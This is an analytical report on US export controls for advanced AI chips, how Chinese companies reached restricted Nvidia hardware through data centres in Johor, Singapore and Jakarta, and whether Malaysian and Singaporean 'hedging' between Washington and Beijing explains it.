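# Southeast Asian Hedging, US Chip Export Controls and Data Centres in Johor and Singapore

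## Background: AI chips, export controls and data centres in Johor and Singapore

Johor is the southernmost state of peninsular Malaysia, and Singapore is the city-state across a narrow strait from it. In the 2020s the two became the centre of Southeast Asia's data-centre industry and one of the main places where Chinese companies use American artificial-intelligence (AI) chips that the United States does not let them buy freely in China. The governments of Malaysia and Singapore follow a policy that scholars of international relations call hedging, which means they keep ties with both the United States and China and guard against risks from each, instead of siding with one. It is not obvious that this policy has much to do with the data centres or with how well the American restrictions work.

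### The chips and the controls

An advanced AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games, and the best known are from Nvidia, a Californian company. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is essentially a very long list of numbers. To train it, engineers repeatedly run large amounts of text through the model and adjust the numbers slightly to improve its output.

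Training a large AI model takes more computation than one chip can do in a reasonable time. A large model of recent years might need roughly 10²⁶ operations. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,000 years, to complete them. If the work were divided evenly among 36,000 such chips, it would take about a month. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, planned to use a cluster of that size in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The finished model also needs chips to run, because each answer to a user requires a new calculation. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that both training and serving take large clusters.

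During training, the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so they have to sit close together and be connected by very fast links. Manufacturers mount them in servers, which are computers without screens or keyboards, and stack the servers in racks. One of Nvidia's current racks holds 72 chips. A data centre is the building that supplies the racks with electricity, cooling and network connections. A cloud operator rents out these machines' computing power over the network, so its customers don't need to own or see them.

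AI chips are in short supply. Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think-tank, found that company leaders consistently name AI chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck in adding computing power, or compute.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced computing chips, and the equipment for making them, to China on 7 October 2022, under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS tightened the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its official reasons were China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces, and the use of AI in military applications. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster,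 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim more broadly, as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, for civilian as well as military purposes.

The restriction is a licence requirement, meaning that the government must approve a given sale to a given buyer. Its strictness depends largely on how readily officials grant licences. For years BIS applied a presumption of denial. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and anything weaker. The Decoder reported that the more powerful Blackwell generation stayed off limits to China. Most of the large Southeast Asian deals involve Blackwell chips.

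The requirement also applies after the first sale. "The law follows the goods", according to US government guidance quoted in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). If a company in Singapore ships a controlled chip on to another country, US law counts that as a re-export and may require a new licence, even if no American takes part.

### One server, from designer to user

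A deal in Jakarta shows how a Chinese company can get access to banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries. The Wall Street Journal uncovered the deal, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises it. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a US-based company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips in total, to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. As of October 2025, Indosat was installing them at its site in Jakarta for INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. The hardware never went to China, and lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time.

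Indosat was the buyer, the data-centre owner and the cloud operator, and Aivres sold to it directly. Other sales often involve more companies. Avellar and Grunewald write that some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell, Super Micro or Gigabyte, and some through middlemen. The few large distributors rarely deal with end customers. They sell to many resellers, which are mostly small and spread around the world. The company that owns the building may only rent space and power to whoever owns the servers.

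A single server could involve five companies in five countries. For example, an American company might design the chips, a Taiwanese firm assemble the server, a reseller in Singapore buy it, a Malaysian cloud operator install it in Johor, and a company in Shanghai rent it by the month. A separate landlord for the building would be a sixth company.

Each company may have a contract only with the companies next to it in the chain. The distributor knows the reseller. The landlord knows whose racks are in the hall and how much electricity they draw, but has no reason to know what they compute. The cloud operator knows the name on the account, which may not be the real user's. US law partly allows for these gaps in knowledge. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means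 to divert the chips. However, an exporter must ask about suspicious signs in a transaction and may not protect itself by avoiding the relevant information.

That last provision matters because suppliers sometimes know who the end user is. In the Jakarta deal, according to the Journal's sources, the server builder Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought anything, so it knew who would use the servers. Nvidia said its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received shipments.

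*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the export controls rest on the assumption that someone can verify who uses the chips and for what after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted parties from getting equivalent compute through the cloud. The controls do not themselves provide any of these abilities.

### Three routes to the same computing power

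A Chinese company that wants to use restricted chips can have the hardware brought into China, buy it through a subsidiary abroad, or rent chips that someone else owns. US law has treated these three routes quite differently, and the rules have changed over time. Press accounts often don't distinguish between them, using words like "banned" and "loophole" for all three.

Bringing the hardware into China without a licence is diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its export terms do not allow. According to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, smugglers usually route the goods through several jurisdictions and front companies, and falsify the export papers or mislabel the products. The Decoder cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained models on thousands of Blackwell chips that came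 to China from data centres in Southeast Asia. Diversion of this kind has been illegal since the controls began. The January 2026 change made approval more likely for applications for the H200 and weaker chips, but not for Blackwell.

A Chinese group's subsidiary can buy the chips and keep them in Singapore or Malaysia, in a building the group controls. BIS has required a licence for such sales since November 2023 under a headquarters test, which depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is based, regardless of where the chips go. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026) explains that this left doubt about whether the older headquarters test still applied. Asia Times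 reports that Chinese technology companies used the interval to buy through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 BIS declared that the requirement had been in force all along, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* treats that guidance as unambiguous. Unlicensed sales of this sort in the intervening year therefore broke the rules, even if the parties believed they were legal.

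Remote access means using chips in another country over a network, without taking possession of them. INF Tech had such an arrangement in Jakarta, and ByteDance has one in Malaysia, where the chips belong to Aolani Cloud, which has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and a Singapore venture-capital firm among its founding investors. Nvidia told the Journal that the rules were meant to allow clouds outside controlled countries, and until late 2026 that was the common understanding of the law.

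An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power. BIS (2026) justified the rule as a way to stop remote arrangements in third countries from circumventing the existing limits on shipments. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence (Stan, 2026). The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely.

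Each route also has to be detected differently. A diverted chip is missing from the location given in its paperwork, so an inspector with a list of serial numbers might notice. A chip bought by a subsidiary is where it should be, so investigators have to find out who owns the subsidiary. With remote access, the chip's location and ownership may both be legitimate, and only the cloud operator's customer records would show who is using it. An inspection that finds every chip in place in a Johor data hall is therefore weak evidence that no Chinese company is using them.

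### Why Johor and Singapore form one market

Singapore is Southeast Asia's digital hub, but it imports both water and power. In 2019, when data centres were consuming 7% of its electricity, it imposed a moratorium on new ones, and operators went across the strait to Johor for cheap land and abundant energy (Chandler, 2025, *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom*). Singapore lifted the moratorium in January 2022, but in 2024 it offered only 300 megawatts of new capacity for the near term (The Star, *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*). Johor is close enough for data to pass between the two with very little delay, or latency, so a company can keep its head office and some of its machines in Singapore and put most of them in Johor, and several do. Princeton Digital Group, a Singapore company, has a large campus in Johor. DayOne,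 formerly the overseas arm of the Chinese operator GDS, has its headquarters in Singapore, runs a very large campus in Johor and broke ground on its first Singapore data centre in July 2025.

Johor's closeness to Singapore should matter less, though, for training AI models than for games, share trading or video, where latency matters because users wait on every response. Training runs for days or weeks on a fixed body of data with no user waiting, and Chandler observes that companies can do it thousands of miles from anyone who will use the result, wherever power and land are cheap. Johor therefore competes for training work with sites around the world.

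The industry measures data centres in megawatts, the electrical power they can supply, because power limits how many machines a building can hold. By Chandler's figures, a medium-sized centre of 40 to 50 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 125,000 homes. The largest AI sites can need 500 megawatts, enough for well over a million homes at the same rate. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, so the 500 racks of the ByteDance cluster would need about 60 megawatts, not counting cooling.

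Megawatt figures do not show whether a data centre holds AI chips or ordinary servers, or who uses them, and some include buildings that are not yet running. The property consultancy Knight Frank put Johor's operational capacity at about 370 megawatts at the end of 2024, while the market-research firm DC Byte gave a figure of over 1,500 megawatts for the same year. DC Byte's figure presumably includes sites that were under construction or only planned.

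### What needs explaining

Southeast Asian governments hedge between the United States and China, US export controls have let some restricted AI chips through and may still do so, and Johor has gained many data centres. These developments are not necessarily connected.

One explanation is that hedging weakens the controls. A government that wants investment from both powers has little reason to check who uses a chip, so restricted compute reaches Chinese companies through its territory. Another is that the controls move the data centres. Chinese companies cannot get the chips at home, so they rent them abroad, and developers build data centres to meet the demand. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) leans towards this second explanation, arguing that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market for US chips. But something else may explain both. *US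 chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes Chinese technology giants and their American counterparts, which had no export controls to escape, coming for land, electricity and a foothold in growing markets.

The timing of Johor's data centre boom does not show whether Chinese demand for restricted chips or the availability of land and power drove it. Singapore's moratorium was pushing operators into Malaysia three years before the first chip rule, which supports the land and power explanation. But the largest surge came later, and the effects of the October 2022 controls are hard to separate from those of ChatGPT, which was released within eight weeks of them and set off the worldwide rush for AI computing. The November 2026 rule may prove a better test. If Chinese demand for restricted chips filled Johor's data centres, cutting it off should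 leave some of them empty, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) already describes Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese customers as at risk. However, Malaysia's boom had begun to slow in 2025 under simultaneous pressure from Washington and from shortages of grid capacity and water, so a slump in 2027 would not have an obvious single cause either.

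## Theory and surveys: what hedging means and what it predicts

International relations scholars took the term "hedging" from finance, where an investor hedges by paying for a second position that gains if the main one loses. They have argued for some twenty years about what the equivalent is for a state. A definition that required only good relations with everybody would fit most countries and explain nothing about Johor's data centres. Some of the scholars' definitions exclude either Malaysia or Singapore.

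### The main definitions

Evelyn Goh's 2005 definition of hedging is one of the most widely used, and she restated it in *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* (The Asan Forum, 2016). In her account, states hedge when they cannot settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality, so they "cultivate a middle position" to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. Balancing means arming or allying against a state that looks threatening, and bandwagoning means siding with it for safety or profit. Goh described Southeast Asian states as hedging by drawing China into regional institutions while helping American forces stay nearby as a deterrent.

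Kuik Cheng-Chwee, of the National University of Malaysia, argues that enduring uncertainty leads weaker states to take a middle position by pursuing two sets of options that counteract each other. Jürgen Haacke lists them in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia* (2019). The "returns-maximising" options include trading with the rising power for economic gain, binding it into institutions and going along with it to a limited extent. The "risk-contingency" options include spreading trade over more partners, using diplomacy to stop any one power from dominating, and building up armed forces and defence partnerships. Malaysia did some of both in the 2010s. It bought four small warships from China and held a first joint naval exercise with it in 2015, and it reportedly kept up more than 75 military activities with the United States.

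Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing hedging* (2015), define hedging more narrowly, as signalling that keeps the great powers unsure how far a smaller state shares their security interests. They exclude activities that involve no security trade-off, such as ordinary trade with both sides. A state that hedges in this sense keeps its autonomy but gives up some of the protection that closer alignment would bring.

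Haacke, of the London School of Economics, wants to tie hedging to risk again. He argues that balancing and bandwagoning are responses to a threat, meaning a state that already looks able and willing to do harm. A risk is a harm that may or may not come, and hedging is a way to make it less likely or less severe. He proposes three criteria for hedging. The state's leaders talk about possible dangers rather than present ones. It makes modest military improvements, such as better surveillance, rather than building up forces to deter or defeat a particular opponent. It also leaves unclear whose side it would take if the worst happened.

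The definitions classify the same countries differently. The table covers the four Southeast Asian countries that the November 2026 rule singles out for chip licences. It gives the classifications by Kuik and by Lim and Cooper as Haacke reports them.

| Country | Goh | Kuik | Lim and Cooper | Haacke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | hedges | hedges lightly | no, an emerging US partner | hedges |
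| Singapore | hedges | hedges heavily | hedges | no, balances against China |
| Indonesia | hedges | hedges heavily | hedges | not assessed |
| Thailand | US ally, on the boundary | hedges | no, a reserved US ally | not assessed |

Kuik distinguishes light hedgers, which defer more to China, from heavy hedgers, which are readier to defy it. Haacke does not count Singapore as a hedger, although it was the only country that the literature had consistently classed as one. In 2016 its prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, said that small countries had "no chance of survival" if rules did not matter. Singapore had ordered advanced submarines from Germany and let American P-8 patrol aircraft operate from the island, while its military ties with China remained much more limited. Malaysian officials, by contrast, avoided calling China a threat, spent little on the navy and gave no clear sign of what they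 would do if the dispute in the South China Sea turned violent.

All of this evidence concerns navies and a maritime dispute, and it ends in early 2019. Haacke's criteria can distinguish between two neighbouring countries that other definitions group together, but they would need to be extended to cover computer chips.

### Neutrality and plain business

Kuik calls hedging "neutrality-plus" because a hedging state seeks insurance as well as staying out of quarrels. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Theorizing Hedging* (2026) summarises his latest book and lists hedging's defining attributes as active neutrality, inclusive diversification and adaptive offsets. In practice, a hedging government declares itself impartial, works with as many partners as it can, and follows a step towards one power with a step towards the other.

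Commercial opportunism is harder to tell apart from hedging, since a government that only wants investment will also deal with everybody. The difference is that a hedger gives something up and an opportunist does not. Haacke quotes Øystein Tunsjø's work on energy security, in which a hedger ends up "foregoing maximum possible profit in order to manage and minimize risk".

Whether a policy counts as hedging also depends on the government's motive. Haacke leaves Chinese-backed port and railway projects out of his assessment of Malaysia because he thinks the government took them on mainly for reasons other than hedging, especially its struggle for legitimacy at home during the corruption scandal over the state fund 1MDB. By the same reasoning, a data hall in Johor full of Chinese tenants is evidence of hedging only if the government meant it as protection against some risk.

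Under Lim and Cooper's definition, hosting the same data centre could count as hedging at one time and not at another. As long as a Malaysian operator could buy American chips and rent them to a Chinese company without objection from Washington, the Malaysian government gave up nothing by hosting both, so it was not hedging. Once the United States attaches national-security conditions to the chips, the country may lose its supply if it hosts Chinese users. A government that still allows it is accepting that risk, which could count as hedging.

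### Does the term cover too much?

Haacke objects that Kuik makes hedging a very large leftover category that covers every mixture between pure balancing and pure bandwagoning. Most countries want both security and profit from the great powers, so it is hard to name a smaller state that would not qualify as a hedger. *Spatiotemporal evolution of hedging effects in Asia-Pacific countries amid Sino-US competition*, a peer-reviewed study based on event data, reports "some agreement" that hedging is a mixed policy, which is the reading Haacke considers the most problematic.

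Kuik (2022) replies that decades of debate have produced criteria that set hedging apart: the state avoids rigid commitments, insists on its impartiality, diversifies without excluding anyone, and deliberately takes measures that counteract each other. He concedes that researchers have applied these criteria "unevenly". They do answer the charge that anything counts as hedging, because they exclude a government that never offset its concessions or one that had promised its territory to a single power.

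Two difficulties remain. Goh advises analysts to judge hedgers over a long period, because they lean one way for a while and then correct themselves. This is sensible, but it allows a defender of the theory to call any lean temporary. She also counts mixed signals as hedging "whether intentionally, or as a result of policy incoherence". A state whose ministries contradict each other by accident would then be hedging, so hedging and poor administration could not be rival explanations. Haacke instead requires a purposive strategy by the country's leaders, which is more useful for the question of chips.

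### Is the room for hedging shrinking?

Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) trace the concept of hedging to a period when the distinction between friend and enemy was less clear than in the Cold War. If hedging depends on that uncertainty, it should become more difficult as the distinction becomes clearer. Alexander Korolev, of the University of New South Wales, first argued this in 2019 and turned the argument into a causal model in *When Hedging Fails* (2025).

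Korolev's model starts with structural uncertainty, his term for doubt about how strong the great powers are and how far they intend to go against each other. While that doubt is high, a smaller state can work with both. As the rivalry intensifies, each power seeks military agreements with countries in the other's neighbourhood and presses them to take sides. It becomes harder for the smaller state to stay equally close to both and offset one with the other. The outcome then depends more on whether it has protection to fall back on and whether its leaders judge their position soberly. Korolev measures failure by lost territory or autonomy. By this standard, Georgia and Ukraine failed, Malaysia and Vietnam succeeded, and the Philippines partly succeeded.

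Korolev describes the five cases as a "plausibility probe", which is weaker than a statistical test. The weakest part of the argument is its account of leaders' prudence, because a policy that ended well easily looks prudent afterwards. He grants that some observers would call Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, reckless, but still treats him as an example of prudence because he questioned the American security guarantee before relying on it.

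Hedging can also fail because governments sometimes lack adequate protection "at any price", as Ciorciari (2019) writes in *The variable effectiveness of hedging strategies*. He contrasts the relatively successful precautions Southeast Asian states took after 1997 against another financial collapse with their less effective ones against Chinese encroachment at sea. A country that fears losing American chips is in a similar position if no other supplier can match them.

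The record so far shows that states have less room to hedge, but hedging has not ended. Goh found in 2016 that it had spread during a decade of growing tension. Vietnam and Myanmar had gained ties with the United States that they previously lacked, and the established hedgers leaned towards Washington while also seeking deeper partnerships with Beijing. Two of Korolev's own three Southeast Asian cases are successes, although he allows that Malaysia's policy may not last. Laïdi and Tiberghien (2026) ask whether eight states, including Indonesia and Vietnam, are giving in to a world of two blocs or using the turbulence to hedge more. Korolev's argument is best read as a claim that governments must give up more to hedge as the rivalry sharpens, and they still differ in whether they will do so.

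Korolev's advice to smaller states bears directly on AI chips, though his examples are wars, alliances and maritime disputes. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How Smaller States Survive a World on Fire*, he separates hedging that limits risk from hedging that seeks gains by "engaging deeply with one power on issues the other sees as sensitive". He recommends the first, and tells smaller states to keep away from the issues most central to the rivalry. Advanced chips are now one of those issues. By his account, a government that sought Chinese tenants for data centres full of American processors would be hedging in the riskier way, even if its officials thought of it as ordinary investment promotion.

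### The ISEAS survey

The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore research institute, surveys opinion in the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) every year. International Intrigue's *The State of Southeast Asia* lists the 2024 respondents as officials, journalists, business people and experts; the survey does not poll the general public. Thairath's *Survey Shows ASEAN Slightly Leans Toward China Over the US* (2026) reports that ISEAS questioned 2,008 people in all 11 member states between 5 January and 20 February for the 2026 edition.

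The best-known question is which power ASEAN should align with if it had to choose. In 2026, 52% chose China and 48% the United States. The answers have moved back and forth:

| Edition | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | behind by about 22 points | ahead |
| 2024 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 2025 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| 2026 | 52% | 48% |

The 2023 gap comes from International Intrigue, the 2024 figures from Malay Mail (2026), and the last two pairs from the Asian Pacific Post's *Southeast Asia Tilts Toward China*.

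The regional average hides a division between countries. *Southeast Asian economies lean toward Beijing* (Yang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily*, reports that support for China was particularly strong in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste. The Nation Thailand's *ASEAN survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner* reports that the Philippines, Myanmar and Vietnam preferred the United States. In Singapore, support for China rose to 66.3%, from less than 50% the year before.

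Some of these differences are too small to mean much. If ISEAS had drawn its 2,008 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points, so a result of 52% would be hard to distinguish from a tie. The average country has only about 180 respondents, which would give a margin of about seven points. The sample is not random, however, and these margins don't account for bias from who was invited and who replied. Singapore's swing looks too large for chance alone, but a change in the mix of respondents could account for part of it.

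Other answers suggest unease about both powers rather than a shift to China's side, which gives governments a reason to hedge. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents called American global leadership their biggest geopolitical concern. Yet Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*, a commentary from ISEAS's own website, notes that more people still worry about China's growing influence than welcome it. Asked what could worsen their impression of China, 30.3% named its interference in ASEAN members' domestic affairs, and 28% its strong-arm tactics in the South China Sea and the Mekong. Malay Mail also reports that 55.2% chose an answer it classes as strategic autonomy.

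The survey is weak evidence of whether it does so. Respondents have to choose between two powers, although the purpose of hedging is to avoid that choice. The question is about ASEAN, not the respondent's own government. Officials are only one of the groups surveyed, and the officials who respond may have no part in decisions on customs, investment or defence.

Opinion also changes faster than policy. The American lead of 22 points disappeared between the 2023 and 2024 editions, while American forces have used bases in Singapore under an agreement that dates from 1990. In 2019, Haacke cited that year's ISEAS survey as a sign that many in Singapore's elite saw China as intent on changing the regional order. Seven years later, two thirds of the Singaporean respondents chose China. Someone who inferred the government's policy from those two surveys would wrongly conclude that Singapore had changed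 sides.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

A government's conduct is better evidence of hedging, provided that one decides beforehand what would count against it. The definitions come mostly from work on alliances and navies, but they imply several predictions about chips and data centres. In each case, a government that only wants business, or one that cannot administer its own rules, should behave differently from one that is hedging.

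The first prediction is that a hedging government should sometimes turn down the more profitable option, while a purely commercial government would always take it. A hedging government might refuse a lucrative Chinese project that would tie it too closely to Beijing, or accept a higher American tariff rather than promise to exclude Chinese companies. The two kinds of government will often make the same choice, since a commercial government would also drop a Chinese tenant if keeping it meant losing more valuable American chips. To tell them apart, we need cases where preserving balance between the US and China loses money even after allowing for likely retaliation. If several years of decisions contain no such case, hedging adds nothing to the commercial explanation.

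A hedging government would also be expected to offset concessions to either power with concessions to the other. Marston, in *The Struggle for Autonomy amidst Great Power Rivalry in Southeast Asia*, describes hedging as deliberate ambiguity that relies on "mutually counteracting acts or signals". A hedging government that tightened chip controls at Washington's request should therefore soon give Beijing something of comparable weight. A government motivated by commerce would make concessions in proportion to the trade at stake, without offsetting them, and a weakly administered one would show no steady pattern.

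This prediction is easy to confirm by accident, because governments make friendly gestures all the time. Suppose a country makes six noticeable gestures to China a year, at random times. The chance that at least one falls within 60 days after a concession to the United States is 1 − e^(−6 × 60/365), or about 63%. An analyst who looks for offsets only after finding the concessions will therefore usually find them, even if the government never intended any. Offsets support the prediction only if they follow concessions more often than the country's usual rate of gestures would produce, or if officials themselves connect the two.

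A third prediction is that a hedging state will enforce American chip controls enough to keep its access to the chips, but not so thoroughly that it drives out Chinese companies. Enforcement should increase when Washington complains and ease when its attention moves elsewhere. A commercial state would do much the same, since it too needs the chips. The two should behave differently when other customers offer to fill the data centres at the same price, because a hedging state would still want to keep some Chinese customers, while a commercial state would have no reason to protect them.

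If weak administration is the problem, customs officers who lack staff and training should miss cigarettes and fuel as readily as processors, whichever power benefits, and more inspectors should improve the results without any change in diplomacy. A hedging state has the capacity to enforce the controls but uses it selectively. Researchers can test for this by comparing enforcement on chips with enforcement on other smuggled goods that pass through the same ports but matter to neither Washington nor Beijing. If officials do equally badly with both, hedging is not needed to explain the failures. A state that had joined the American side would look for violations on its own initiative and do more than Washington asked.

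Finally, a hedger should prepare a fallback before it needs one. It might pay for some Chinese or other non-American computing equipment while American chips are still better and available. A commercial government would wait until the alternative was worth buying on its merits, and a weak one might announce a programme and never fund it. Finding a fallback would be stronger evidence of hedging than finding none would be against it because, as Ciorciari points out, there may be none to buy.

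All three explanations can apply to the same country. A foreign ministry may hedge while a state government chases investors and a customs office lacks the staff to inspect shipments. Lax enforcement is then part of the hedge only if national leaders knew about it and chose to allow it. Evidence of that would be an order not to inspect, a refusal to fund inspectors after repeated warnings, or prosecutors dropping a case after a diplomatic visit.

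## The text of US export rules: how they reach a server in Malaysia

Judging whether a Southeast Asian government enforces American chip controls selectively depends on knowing what the controls require on its territory. For most of Johor's data centre boom, the controls required less than press accounts suggested. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence and, on the common reading of the law, rent them to a company in Shanghai. The November 2026 rule changed the treatment of both purchases and rentals, by different means, and it treats American and Malaysian operators differently.

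### How US law follows a chip abroad

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, cover re-exports and in-country transfers as well as shipments from the United States. A reseller in Singapore that trucks a server to Johor is re-exporting it. The regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in the end user or end use within one foreign country, so a server can undergo a transfer without being moved if its owner puts it to a different use.

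Many AI servers are made in Asia and never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings them under American law. It covers an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is a product of US technology. All leading chip factories depend on such equipment, so an AI chip from a Taiwanese factory is subject to the EAR even if its designer is not American.

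BIS has widened the foreign direct product rule several times. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China* (2025) lists additions from December 2024. The version for advanced computing chips now applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that the November 2026 rule kept this scope while abolishing most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

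American officers have no police powers in Malaysia, so they cannot seize a server in Johor even when the US has jurisdiction over it. The US government can prosecute or fine people who come within reach of its courts, and it can stop a company from getting any more controlled goods. Losing access to those goods is the more serious sanction for a data-centre operator, because its business depends on the next generation of chips.

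### From the 2009 opinion to the 2026 guidance

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the opinion was one of a series. BIS had also held that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server without exporting it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The EAR regulated goods, software and technology, and a cloud customer used these without receiving them.

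Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China* summarises the October 2022 controls, which added certain high-performance chips to the list of controlled goods and required licences for items going to supercomputers in China. The controls did not change the 2009 cloud opinion, which predates concern about large AI models, so renting computing power remained outside the controls.

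The October 2023 package was meant to close loopholes in the first year's rules, according to the same firm's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. It took effect on 17 November 2023. It included the headquarters test and extended licence requirements to groups of countries that then included Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were outside those groups, so a buyer there needed a licence only if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a place covered by the test, or if some other restriction applied.

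The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have changed that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended licensing to the whole world, but largely exempted a group of close allies and set quotas for most other countries. Malaysia and Singapore were each limited through 2027 to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, not counting imports by specially approved companies. The framework also put a new control on the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some advanced AI models. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, amid protests from industry and several US partners.

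Two months later, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand because it was concerned that chips were reaching China through those countries. The department did not issue the draft, and a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent could import chips without a licence for another sixteen months.

In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS explained why the headquarters test had never lapsed for Chinese subsidiaries. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS reasoned that the test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so a promise not to enforce that rule could not suspend the test. The promise covered only licence requirements based on destination, in transactions that involved no company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

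None of this applied to renting. Congress had been working on that separately through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, so that BIS could require a licence for remote access. The Senate has not passed it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed it as upcoming legislation on 4 December.

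### Controlling the chip instead of the service

The November 2026 rule goes as far as BIS could without that Act. It controls the delivery of the chip and makes the need for a licence depend on who will use the chip once installed, but it does not declare renting to be an export. Wiley Rein judges that the rule "materially narrows" the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Throughout, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" semiconductors for what earlier rules called advanced computing or AI chips, after an executive order replaced the term.

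The data-centre control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers exports, re-exports and transfers. It applies when the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, which consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", so it can reach Johor, although Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes it as a control on data centres *in* the embargoed countries.

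"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and wilful ignorance is no defence. A server builder that has seen its Malaysian customer's pitch to investors, with a Chinese AI lab listed as the main tenant, has knowledge even if no contract mentions the lab. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Such a warning may make it harder for an operator to plead ignorance if it did not ask who its clients were.

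The access may be direct or indirect, so if a Johor operator rents machines to a Singapore reseller that rents them on to a lab in Hangzhou, the lab's use counts. Under the rule, data centres and chip exporters also have to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A startup with Chinese shareholders and a real head office in Singapore may pass the headquarters test, but the operator still has to look into its ownership.

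Suppose an operator in Johor bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 to serve a Malaysian telephone company, and in 2027 it wants to rent them all to a lab in Shanghai. The original sale was lawful and the chips will not move. But renting them to the lab changes their end use, which the EAR treats as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the person who now has the chips took no part in the original transaction.

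Foreign parts in its servers do not exempt the operator either. The EAR's *de minimis* provisions exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American content, usually up to 25% of their value, but the data-centre control has no such minimum. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision because it applies to the controlled chip inside a server even if the server was made abroad.

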